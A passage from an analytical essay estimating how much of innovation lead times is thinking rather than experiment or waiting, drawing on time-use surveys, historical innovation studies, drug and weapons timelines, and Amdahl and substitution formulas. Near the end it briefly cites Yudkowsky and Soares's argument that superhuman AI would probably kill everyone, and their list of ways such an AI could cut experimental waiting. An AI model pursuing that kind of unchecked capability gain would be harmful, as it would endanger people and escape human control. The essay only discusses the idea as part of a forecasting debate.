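Most of the uncertainty about how much of the delay was thinking comes from licensing. If the NRC's staff spent the licensing period working through difficult safety questions, faster thinkers could have saved up to two years. If applications mostly sat in a queue, faster thinkers would have saved very little unless they also cleared the backlog.

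The table leaves out one way fast thinking could have shortened production. Utilities started building with incomplete designs partly because finishing the designs first would have delayed construction. If engineers had needed almost no time, a utility could have started just as early with a complete design and avoided much of the rework. Eliminating all 8 months that Forsyth and colleagues attribute to rework would raise the ceiling from 1.48 to about 1.6. But some rework would have remained, because builders also make mistakes and regulators would still have changed their rules after an accident.

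## How do scientists and engineers divide their working time?

Historical records seldom show whether people were thinking or waiting, which is why the estimates of thinking time for the bomb, radar, insulin and nuclear plants have such wide ranges. Surveys of working hours are of limited help. Even if scientists spend 40 percent of their hours thinking, the share of a project's time spent waiting for thought can be enormously different. Most of the surveys also don't measure thinking, and the largest American ones measure paperwork instead.

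### What the 42 percent measures

The best-known figure for American scientists is that administration takes 42 percent of the time they give to federally funded projects. This is the average of estimates collected by the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce the paperwork attached to research grants. In autumn 2005 the FDP invited 23,325 academics who led or co-led such projects to fill in an online questionnaire, and 6,081 gave valid answers (Rockwell 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*).

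The FDP repeated the exercise in 2012 with 13,453 principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, and got 42 percent again. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, break the time down:

| Activity | Share of time on federally funded research |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award, such as purchasing and managing staff | 13.6% |
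| Writing reports for the funder | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award, such as applying for approvals | 5.7% |

The 42 percent is therefore a share of the time that principal investigators spend on federally funded research. It is not a share of their whole working week, which also includes teaching, committees and research with other funding. The investigators in the 2012 survey spent 49.8 percent of their working time on research, and 72.8 percent of that research time on federal projects. Multiplying the averages gives a rough share of all working time:

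0.498 × 0.728 × 0.423 = 0.153, or about 15 percent

A third survey, in 2018, gave a slightly higher figure, 44.3 percent. Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, equates this with about 12 hours a week, which would be a quarter of a 49-hour week. The share of the whole week is unlikely to have risen from 15 to 25 percent in six years, so at least one of these conversions is probably wrong. But even 25 percent is far less than 42 percent.

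The figure is easy to misquote. Good Science Project's *Reducing Bureaucracy* cites the 2018 survey (11,167 respondents) and correctly describes the figure as a share of research time on federal projects. A few paragraphs later, it drops that qualification and says bureaucracy shouldn't take up "nearly half of scientists' time."

The figure may also have changed more between the surveys than it appears to. Rockwell writes that the 2005 survey left out time spent writing new proposals, while the 2012 survey counted it. If so, the comparable figure for 2012 would be only 32 percent, and the burden would have fallen a good deal. But many people probably counted proposals in 2005 anyway, since they put 22.6 percent of their time under activities before the award, close to the 21.1 percent in 2012. Only about a quarter of those invited replied to each survey, and those most annoyed by paperwork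 may have been the most likely to reply.

Some of the 42 percent is spent thinking, because a scientist who writes a proposal has to work out what to test and how. Schneider and colleagues accept that this may add to the content of the research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that researchers in the 2018 survey estimated that about 38 percent of their proposal time contributed directly to their scholarship. Applying that share to the 2012 figures would move about 6 percentage points from administration to research and reduce the 42 percent to 36. Myers suspects that 38 percent is too low, since respondents to a survey about burdens have a reason to describe applications as a waste of time.

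Myers also analysed the plans of 2,640 professors who raise money for their research. Among professors who expected similar funding, those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less time on research. This could be because writing proposals helps to develop the research, but Myers could not fully rule out that professors with a promising idea plan to do more of both.

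### How much of the week is research?

*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 American research universities. The professors expected to work 49 hours a week over the next five years. They planned to spend 37 percent of that time on research, 27 percent on teaching, 16 percent on administration, 9 percent on fundraising, 4 percent on clinical work and 7 percent on everything else. These figures are forecasts, and only 3.3 percent of those invited completed the survey.

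Adam Tickell's review of research bureaucracy for the British government used a 2016 trade union survey of 18,000 academics. Research Professional News reports that academics employed only to do research spent just over a third of their time doing it, while those who also taught spent 14 percent.

The journal Nature surveyed researchers the same year. According to Chemistry World, they spent an average of 38 percent of their time on research, 16 percent on writing papers and 10 percent on grant applications. Those under 35 spent more than half their time on research, and those 45 or over spent less than 30 percent.

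Much of the disagreement between these surveys is about what counts as research:

| Group | Research as a share of all work | How the survey defined research |
|---|---|---|
| US principal investigators, 2012 | 50% | Includes proposals, reports and grant administration |
| US professors, 2022–23 | 37% | Includes supervising others, but not fundraising |
| Respondents to Nature, 2016 | 38% | Excludes writing papers and grant applications |
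| UK research-only academics, 2016 | just over 33% | Excludes grant writing, meetings and supervising postgraduates |
| UK academics who also teach, 2016 | 14% | Excludes teaching and student administration |

The two American surveys roughly agree if fundraising is counted as research, which brings research to 46 percent of the week in the later survey.

None of these surveys separates thinking from laboratory work. The FDP's "active research" category, for example, covers reading, designing studies, running experiments, analysing data and publishing.

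### Watching chemists and engineers at work

A much older study did separate them. For Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, trained observers checked what each chemist was doing at two random moments a day for nine days. This avoids relying on people's memory of how they spent their time. The preliminary results cover about 18,000 observations of chemists at 45 industrial organisations:

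| Activity | Average share of time | Range between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication, including reading and writing | 33.4% | 15.7–61.4% |
| Using equipment | 23.4% | 0–70.1% |
| Business communication | 10.4% | 0.8–40.0% |
| Personal and social | 9.8% | 0–33.6% |
| Treating data | 6.4% | 0–31.6% |
| Setting up equipment | 6.2% | 0–25.9% |
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0% | 0–25.6% |
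| Miscellaneous | 4.4% | 0–13.6% |

Cognitive work could take up anywhere from 6 to 46 percent of chemists' working time. The low figure counts only thinking or planning alone. The high one adds the treatment of data and all scientific communication, assuming that chemists also think while they read articles or argue about results. Even the high figure may be too low, because an observer can't tell whether somebody watching a distillation is also working out what to try next. The variation between groups is just as large, so an average for chemists is a poor guide to a particular project.

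*The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information* covers two field studies of this kind, with about 2,200 chemists and physicists in all.

There is less evidence about engineers. A team that included Carol Tenopir of the University of Tennessee spent whole days watching 103 engineers who designed and tested products at six high-technology firms in the United States and India. The engineers spent about a quarter of their day finding or using information. They surely spent some of that time thinking, but the figure leaves out any thinking they did without consulting anything.

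Marquart's *A Novel Approach to Measuring the Time Impact of Oversight Activities* addresses a question closer to the FDP's. About 450 engineers at one company signed up for a 2015 survey of how they spent their time. In the preliminary results, technical work took 49.3 percent of the time spent on US government projects, and no other activity took as much as 10 percent. "Technical work" again combines calculation with testing and building.

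### Counting tasks instead of hours

Another way to estimate how much research is cognitive is to list a scientist's tasks and judge each one. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* does this for medical scientists, using 14 tasks from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch's researchers judged that six of the 14 tasks, or 43 percent, require only abstract reasoning skills, including writing grant applications and teaching. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials.

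The 43 percent is a share of tasks, not of time, and one task may take up half the week while another takes an hour a month. Weighting the tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings gives 40 percent, but importance doesn't measure time either. Following safety procedures is rated the most important task on the list, yet it may add only minutes to a day's work.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Epoch classified planning and directing studies as needing more than abstract reasoning, presumably because somebody has to coordinate people and equipment. That suits Epoch's purpose of judging how easily reasoning models could take over research jobs, but for dividing a lead time, much of the planning would count as thinking. On the other hand, Epoch classified standardising drug dosages as needing only reasoning, although it requires experimental data. Epoch also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort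 the tasks of 12 research occupations, separating those that need a physical presence from those that need only complex use of a computer. Epoch concluded that much of research involves physical work or managing long, complicated projects.

AI tools are probably changing how researchers spend their time. Myers and colleagues finished collecting their data in March 2023, and the other surveys are older, so none of them covers scientists who hand work to AI agents. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, June 2026) lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and development, such as monitoring training runs. Epoch AI made the list because the original O\*NET database describes computer scientists' work too vaguely to track automation. It estimates how far current systems automate each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for work that needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are judgements about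 who does the work, and they don't measure how many hours people save.

Measuring the hours would not settle the matter. If AI halves the time needed for a task that takes up 40 percent of a researcher's week, and she does the same amount of everything as before, the task takes up 25 percent of a shorter week. If she uses the saved time to do more of the same task, like the researcher with the charts in METR's example, the shares may not change.

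### From hours to months

Surveys of principal investigators leave out most of the people in their laboratories. Rockwell points out that the FDP's figures exclude administration by laboratory staff and trainees, who also do much of the bench work. An investigator may spend all day on proposals while three students run experiments, so her hours are a poor measure of how the project's time is spent.

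Waiting for approval or peer review takes up very few working hours, so surveys of time use hardly record it. For example, only 73 of the 99 institutions invited to the first FDP survey took part, partly because some could not finish their ethics reviews of the questionnaire in time. The reviewing itself can't have taken many hours, since the questions were multiple-choice.

An invented project shows how large the difference can be. A small laboratory tests a drug in mice, and its staff put in 1,000 hours of work over 100 weeks:

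| Stage | Weeks | Hours of work | Cognitive hours | What the project is waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the experiment | 4 | 140 | 140 | Thought |
| Approval by the animal-care committee | 10 | 40 | 0 | Permission |
| Breeding the mice | 16 | 120 | 0 | Mice |
| Treating and monitoring the mice | 40 | 500 | 100 | The experiment |
| Analysing the results and writing them up | 6 | 160 | 160 | Thought |
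| Peer review | 24 | 40 | 0 | Editors and reviewers |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | |

Cognitive work takes up 40 percent of the working hours, but thinking holds up the project for only 10 of its 100 weeks. If the staff could think instantly, they would finish in 90 weeks, or 1.11 times as fast. Putting the 40 percent into Amdahl's formula would give 60 weeks, or 1.67 times as fast, which overstates the gain for two reasons. A quarter of the thinking happens while the mice are being treated, so doing it faster saves no time. The planning and analysis are also concentrated in a few busy weeks, while the approval, breeding and peer review together take half of the project's weeks but only a fifth of its working hours.

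The cognitive share of working hours also depends on whom the survey covers. If the head of the laboratory did 100 hours of the planning and analysis and 25 hours of the paperwork, a survey of laboratory heads would put the cognitive share at 80 percent. If the laboratory used more mice and its technicians worked another 1,500 hours, the share for the whole staff would fall to 16 percent. In both cases, thinking would still hold up the project for ten weeks.

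Counting hours can also make thinking look less important than it is. Suppose 50 technicians collect data for two weeks, and then one theorist takes 20 weeks to interpret them, with everyone working 40 hours a week. The theorist accounts for 17 percent of the hours but 91 percent of the calendar time. An Amdahl calculation based on hours would give a maximum speedup from faster thinking of 1.2 times, while the true maximum is 11 times.

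Surveys of hours are more useful for showing how other duties prolong a piece of thinking. The professors in Myers and colleagues' survey expected to spend about 18 hours a week on research. A problem that needs 40 hours of thought would take one of them more than two weeks, even if she spent all her research time on it. A British academic who spends 14 percent of a 40-hour week on research would need about seven weeks, of which one week's worth is thinking and the rest is institutional delay.

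Less paperwork would therefore speed up a project that often waits for its leader to make a decision. In the 2012 survey, investigators estimated that enough administrative help could free about four hours a week for active research. With 22 hours a week instead of 18, the professor would solve the 40-hour problem about three days sooner. An AI system that thought at her speed but worked day and night would solve it in less than two days.

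Halbert and Ackoff's method could measure lead times more directly if an observer recorded, at random moments, what a project was waiting for instead of what each chemist was doing. In the laboratory with the mice, the project would be waiting for thought in about one observation in ten, however many people were thinking at the time.

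## Do surveys of many innovations show the same division?

The atomic bomb, radar and recombinant insulin can mislead as examples because they are famous for having worked, and by the end each had a customer who badly wanted it. A government at war speeds up approvals that might delay a peacetime project for years. It also starts building factories before the research is finished, so construction can hide the time spent thinking. And hardly anyone writes histories of machines that never worked because nobody had the right idea.

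Leaving out failed projects can badly distort estimates of how lead time divides. Suppose a technology needs an insight that is equally likely to arrive at any moment and takes 20 years on average, followed by 10 years of experiments and construction. About 39 percent of projects will get the insight within ten years, after an average wait of 4.6 years. A historian who studied only those projects would conclude that thinking took 31 percent of the lead time and that the Amdahl ceiling was 1.46. Across all projects, thinking takes 67 percent and the ceiling is 3.

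Surveys of many innovations help because they include obscure and unhurried projects. But most still start from products that people ended up using, so they are also biased towards success.

### Tracing weapons back to their ideas

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its research had been worth the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a cargo plane. Each team had about three months to look for ideas that an earlier system had not used and trace them back as far as 1945.

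The teams documented 710 "events". Each event began with a novel idea and ended with the first demonstration that the idea was feasible, so it combined thinking and experiment. Events from basic research aimed at a specific problem reached systems development after about nine years. Some from undirected basic research took 20 years or more.

Surprisingly, 41 percent of the events for the Lance missile came after development had started, as did 60 percent of those for Minuteman II. Before work began on Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo plane, officials had received assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but it did not. The designers had extrapolated from experience, sometimes too optimistically.

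A historian who treated research and development as separate stages would therefore assign much of the new thinking to the wrong stage. But the percentages count events and don't measure how long each one delayed a missile, which could be a year or no time at all.

Hindsight also contains some evidence of institutional delay. It examined a sample of important scientific contributions by people who were not recognised experts. Fairly often, colleagues knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher had to move elsewhere and find new funding. A survey that recorded only stages would count those months of delay as research.

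### The same question with an earlier start

The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covered magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can examine them).

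TRACES covered events as far back as the 1850s. It classified about 70 percent of them as "nonmission" research, done without the application in mind, and these events peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The Defense Department's teams had classified only about 9 percent of their events as science. Each result suited the study's sponsor, but the two are easy to reconcile. The Defense Department's search went back only to 1945, so it missed the physics of the 1920s, and the studies covered different sorts of product, such as missiles and the electron microscope.

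For dividing a lead time, the disagreement is mostly about when the lead time begins. In TRACES, conception to demonstration took about nine years on average, so most of the nonmission research was finished before anyone had conceived of the product. The decades of that research count only if the lead time starts with the underlying science, as radar's would if it were counted from Hertz in 1886.

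Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, followed this up for the Foundation in *Interactions of Science and Technology in the Innovative Process* (1973). Its researchers dated the first conception and first realisation of ten innovations, three of which came from the earlier study:

| Innovation | First conception | First realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
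| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Electrophotography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Input-output economic analysis | 1936 | 1964 | 28 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |

The average lead time for the surveyed innovations is 19.2 years, almost three times as long as it took to get from the discovery of fission to the atomic bomb. Input-output analysis, a method for calculating how much each industry buys from the others, took 28 years. It needed no factory, but it did need statistics and computers, so those years can't simply be counted as thinking time.

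These dates are not very firm. *How Is Science Done?*, a college teaching text, has a similar table in which photocopying took 15 years, from 1935 to 1950, whereas Battelle's 22 years end in 1959, when Xerox introduced its first really successful office copier. The textbook also lists 32 years for radar, starting in 1907, and 26 for nuclear energy, starting in 1919. Neither the textbook nor Battelle's table divides these intervals by cause.

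*Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, measures a later part of the process. Mansfield asked 76 large American firms about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Without recent academic research, about a tenth could not have been developed or would have been substantially delayed. For these, the average gap between the end of the academic research and the first sale or use was about seven years. That average is probably too low for science in general, because Mansfield counted research as recent only if it came within 15 years of the innovation. Some observers, especially in the drug industry, told him that 15 years was too short.

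### What firms spend on each stage

Another Mansfield study, *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), came closer to dividing up the work itself. It compared 50 pairs of firms, each made up of a Japanese and an American company of similar size in the same industry. The firms reported how they had divided the cost of a new product introduced in 1985 among six stages, from applied research to marketing.

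American firms spent 18 percent of the money on applied research, 8 percent on working out what the product had to do and 17 percent on a prototype or pilot plant. Japanese firms spent a slightly smaller share on each. The two countries differed more in the later stages, where Japanese firms spent 44 percent of the money on tooling, equipment and factories and American firms spent 23 percent. American firms spent twice as large a share as Japanese firms on marketing before the launch.

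In an older and cruder breakdown, published in 1967, the American executive Robert Charpie attributed 40 to 60 percent of the effort to preparing for manufacture and 5 to 10 percent to research and invention. Research took a similar share of the money spent on the atomic bomb, about 8 percent. Both breakdowns are equally poor guides to how the time was divided.

Mansfield also asked how long innovation took, from the start of applied research to the first commercial introduction. American firms thought they needed 6 percent more time than their Japanese rivals, and Japanese firms put the difference at 18 percent. Some answers were guesses, because executives had to estimate their competitors' times.

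A separate sample of 30 pairs avoided that problem, since each firm reported only its own times. It also separated products based on a firm's own technology from those based on technology developed elsewhere. Japanese and American firms took about equally long when they used their own technology. When they used technology developed elsewhere, Japanese firms needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money, while American firms saved almost no time or money.

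A firm that adopts outside technology starts with much of the research already done. If that saves a quarter of the time, the project runs 1.33 times as fast, within the range of 1.25 to 1.5 suggested by estimates of how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb project. In both cases the borrower received test results as well as ideas, so faster thinking alone would presumably have saved less time.

The American firms' results are a reason not to assume even that much. These firms developed products faster when they used outside technology than when they used their own, but took longer to bring them to market. Mansfield found that they spent heavily on positioning such products in the market, whereas Japanese firms were more likely to adapt the technology and cut production costs. The two groups of products may also have differed in difficulty, since many of those based on outside technology imitated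 something already on sale.

### Paying to finish sooner

A recorded lead time depends partly on how much a firm chose to spend. A firm can finish a product sooner by trying several designs at once or ordering tools before the design is final, but both raise the cost. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated this trade-off for 29 product innovations and studied what made it steeper or shallower. They measured steepness by the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage by which cost changes when the time changes by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −2, for example, finishing 1 percent sooner costs about 2 percent more.

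The elasticity usually gets larger as a firm hurries more. One formula with this property is:

C(t) = V × exp[ φ / (t/α − 1) ]

C is the cost of finishing in time t, V is the lowest possible cost, α is a minimum time that no amount of money can shorten, and φ sets how steeply the cost rises. The table uses invented values of $10 million for V, two years for α and 0.5 for φ.

| Time taken (years) | Cost ($ million) | Elasticity |
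|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 16.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 27.2 | −3 |
| 2.5 | 73.9 | −10 |

A firm that chose the four-year schedule could have finished in three years by spending another $10.7 million. That extra year is closer to institutional delay than to technical delay, because the firm could have worked faster but preferred to save the money. The stage surveys would all divide the year among research, prototypes and tooling instead of counting it as institutional delay.

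Very cheap thinking could lead firms to choose shorter schedules even when thinking is not on the critical path. Hurrying would cost much less if most of the added expense is for extra engineers, but little would change if most of it is for a second set of tools.

The Japanese firms in Mansfield's survey were both faster and cheaper than the American firms, so their speed didn't come just from spending more. Mansfield suggests that part of their advantage may have come from overlapping the stages of a project, using networks of subcontractors and communicating better between departments. All three are matters of organisation, so some of the American firms' extra time may have been institutional delay.

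### Weapons and medicines

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, has studied weapons schedules for decades. *Selected Acquisition Report Data and Analytics*, by its researchers Leonard and Wallace, describes a database of costs and milestone dates for more than 300 major programmes. The milestones mark officials' decisions, so the dates don't show what a programme was waiting for in between.

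Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, found that the time to design and develop a weapon had apparently lengthened over the decades, though it varied a great deal within each decade. They found no single policy that would shorten it, and no strong link between a programme's planned length and how well it kept to schedule. Some programmes with fairly short planned schedules did well, so a long planned schedule does not prove that the work needed all that time.

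Drezner and Smith found no relationship between cost growth and schedule slips in these programmes, so the delays don't produce a cost curve like the one above. A programme may save money this year by slowing down and then pay its engineers for longer, so the two effects can cancel.

Later figures seem to show the opposite trend. Slides from MITRE (2016), a non-profit that advises the US government, give the average time from the start of engineering development to the production decision as 90 months in the 1990s, 76 in the 2000s and 52 in the 2010s. If the slides group programmes by starting date, the figure for the 2010s is too low, because only quick programmes could have started in that decade and reached a decision by 2016. The Electric Power Research Institute's figures for nuclear plants had a related weakness, since many of the recent plants were still unfinished.

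Drug development has better-defined stages. After laboratory and animal work, a company tests a drug for safety in a small group of people (Phase I), looks for signs that it works (Phase II), and runs large trials to confirm it (Phase III) before applying for approval. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and two partners published average times in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). The three phases took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and regulatory review took another 1.3, a total of 10.5 years.

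Recombinant insulin took 22 months from the first injection to the application and five and a half months in review. By these averages, it went through human trials about five times as fast as a typical modern drug. Doctors had been giving patients animal insulin for decades, so nobody needed a long trial to find out whether the hormone worked. Estimates of experiment time based on insulin would be far too low for most drugs. Even the averages describe a select group, because only 7.9 percent of the drug programmes that entered Phase I won approval.

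Clinical trial phases also overlap, because companies often start the next phase before the last one has ended. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, put the average lengths of the three phases at 33.1, 37.9 and 45.1 months, which adds up to 116.1. But only 80.8 months passed between the start of Phase I and the application for marketing approval, so adding up the phases would overstate that time by 44 percent. Review took another 16 months.

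### The shares side by side

The breakdowns in the table are not strictly comparable. The first three columns of figures are shares of cost or effort, and the last is a share of time. The medicines column uses BIO's figures and leaves out everything before the first human trial.

| Stage | Closest category | US firms, cost | Japanese firms, cost | Charpie, effort | Medicines, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
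| Research | Thinking and experiment | 18% | 14% | 5–10% | – |
| Specification or design | Mostly thinking | 8% | 7% | 10–20% | – |
| Prototype or pilot plant | Experiment, some thinking | 17% | 16% | – | – |
| Human trials | Mostly experiment | – | – | – | 88% |
| Tooling and factories | Production | 23% | 44% | 40–60% | – |
| Manufacturing start-up | Production and experiment | 17% | 10% | 5–15% | – |
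| Marketing start-up | None | 17% | 8% | 10–20% | – |
| Regulatory review | Institutional, some thinking | – | – | – | 12% |

Only specification is mostly thinking, and even that includes time spent getting departments and customers to agree. Applied research and prototypes each contain many design-test cycles, and the accounts don't separate design time from test time. Much of manufacturing start-up consists of finding out why the first units are faulty, as at Oak Ridge, so it can't all be counted as production. Marketing before a launch doesn't fit any of the four categories unless the finished product sits in a warehouse until the marketing is done.

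Institutional delay makes up very little of the cost shares, because waiting costs little. In the medicines column, some of it is counted within the trials, because a company that needs a year to raise money for Phase III will have a longer gap between phases. Regulatory review is the only stage with an institutional name, but reviewers spend some of that time reading and thinking.

The cost shares can still give a rough upper limit on the speedup from faster thinking. If research, specification and prototypes were all thinking, they would make up 43 percent of the American total and 37 percent of the Japanese one. If each stage took the same share of the critical path as it did of the money, the Amdahl ceilings would be 1.75 and 1.59. These are somewhat higher than the ceilings of 1.45 to 1.55 for the bomb (counted from the discovery of fission), insulin (counted from 1973) and the nuclear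 plants, but they depend on the generous assumption that prototype work involved no waiting for tests.

The conversion from money to months matters more than the difference between the countries. If a month of tooling cost three times as much as a month of anything else, the first three stages would take 51 percent of the time in the American firms and 53 percent in the Japanese ones. Both ceilings would rise to about 2, and the Japanese ceiling would be higher even though the Japanese firms spent a smaller share of their money on those stages.

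For medicines, stage times alone set no useful upper limit on thinking time, because the company could in principle have spent any month of a trial waiting for somebody to interpret the data. Ruling that out would require the dates on which each trial enrolled its patients, finished treating them and delivered its results. If a trial had to follow patients for a year to see whether a drug worked, at least that year was experiment time.

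## Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Fast thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year, but a company that reasoned better might need fewer trials. In the earlier model of a project with 20 design-test cycles, halving the number of cycles saved more time than instant thinking did. The time saved therefore depends largely on whether a better thinker could learn from five experiments what people learn from twenty.

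### The case for fewer tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. An essay in the book's online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, answers the objection that such an AI would have to wait for test results. It concedes that even extremely fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait, as Amdahl's law implies.

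The essay then lists ways a good reasoner may reduce the waiting. The reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one messy experiment and untangle the data afterwards. It may also build faster equipment. For example, instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one at a time, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them. Or it may skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

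*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most useful ones and analyse their results.

Some of these methods need only thought, but others need new equipment. For example, somebody would have to develop and test a bacterium that could make every drug, which could take longer than ordering the drugs.

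The supplement's example of people working on their own bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which finished its 15-year plan two years early, only 1.15 times as fast as planned. The project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. It could have gone much faster if it had started with them, but people had to develop those methods first.

Einstein is a better example of thought replacing a test. According to the supplement, eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, during the 1919 eclipse, but the wait did not delay real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years must start in 1911, when Einstein predicted about half the correct bending of starlight from an early version of his ideas. By 1915 he had corrected the figure through further theory, without waiting for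 an eclipse.

Few development projects suit reasoning as well as Einstein's did. He was looking for a simple law and had precise astronomical data to check it against. A drug developer may have thousands of plausible molecules and no equation to predict how each will affect a patient's liver.

### Wings, engines and antibodies

Aircraft designers have replaced many tests with calculation. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Computer models of airflow let Boeing's engineers reject most of the poor designs without building them.

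The 787 still took longer to develop than the 767, with about 90 months from launch to airline service compared with about 50, largely because of trouble with suppliers and assembly. The aircraft were too different for a fair comparison, but wing tests evidently did not delay the 787. Better calculation may have improved the wing without shortening the aircraft's development.

The engine maker Cummins went further with a 6.7-litre diesel that it began selling in 2007. Its engineers designed the engine almost entirely by computer and used physical tests mainly to confirm the design. This cut development time by an estimated 10 to 15 percent, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18 times. The computer models relied on years of laboratory measurements of how diesel burns, so Cummins was partly reusing old experiments.

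AI has recently reduced the testing needed in one part of drug research. The American company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its model Chai-2 had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. In a single round of laboratory tests, about 16 percent of the designs bound to their target, more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier computational methods. At a hundredth of Chai-2's rate, a team would need to test about 600 designs to expect one success.

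Half of the targets had at least one design that worked. If every design had the same 16 percent chance of working, a set of 20 would contain a success about 97 percent of the time. So the failures must have been concentrated in certain targets, where another round of 20 might not have helped much. The comparison is also limited to other computer methods and to the first step towards a medicine, before animal tests and human trials.

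### What calculation cannot supply

Sometimes a calculation fails because nobody has measured one of the numbers in it. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but the bomb's fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel. Although a faster computer would have repeated the mistake, a better thinker might have questioned the assumption and asked for a laboratory measurement. That would have been far cheaper than the bomb test, but it would still have been an experiment.

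In other cases the physics is known but too complicated to calculate in full. Physicists at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel capsules with lasers to produce nuclear fusion, used simulations to design experiments that they hoped would succeed by 2012. Small flaws in the capsules and uneven compression mattered more than the simulations had predicted. In December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and redesign, the physicists first got more energy from the fuel than the lasers delivered.

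The third problem is that small errors can grow. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, discusses machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that this limits how useful intelligence can be. Weather forecasters, for example, have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and any error in them grows with time. If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days. Extra thought without better measurements might not extend it at all.

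Sotala accepts these limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. He concludes that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice, although he thinks physics would probably need new experiments.

That seems right for most engineering, because designers can often avoid what they can't predict. An aircraft designer has to know how much lift a wing produces but not where each eddy of air will go. Medical researchers have less choice, because they have to work with the human body as it is.

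Another of his examples shows how a forecast can fail without any chaos. A professor used three variables to predict how Poland's economy would respond to capitalism, and expected unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10. It rose more slowly, apparently because the government was less ruthless about closing factories than it had promised. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution to the next model. But the professor learned he needed this variable by watching what happened, and experiments provide that kind of information.

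### A formula for substitution

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Suppose it is 0.5 for reasoning and experiments. If experiments become 10 percent more expensive relative to reasoning, a team trying to keep its costs down will use about 5 percent more reasoning per experiment. At an elasticity of zero, the team can't change the mix.

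A common formula assumes that this elasticity stays the same however much of each input the team uses:

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, L the amount of reasoning and K the amount of experimentation, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a is the importance of reasoning at the start. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

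If ρ = −1 and the amount of experimentation stays at 1, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/L]

This is Amdahl's law, where a is the share of the work that gets faster and L is its speedup. It is therefore a special case with an elasticity of 0.5. In a project that alternates between thinking and testing, it applies when people think faster but still need the same number of tests.

For any negative ρ, L^ρ approaches zero as reasoning grows without limit, so the speed of research approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1 and 32 when ρ = −0.2.

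| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the reasoning | With 1,000 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

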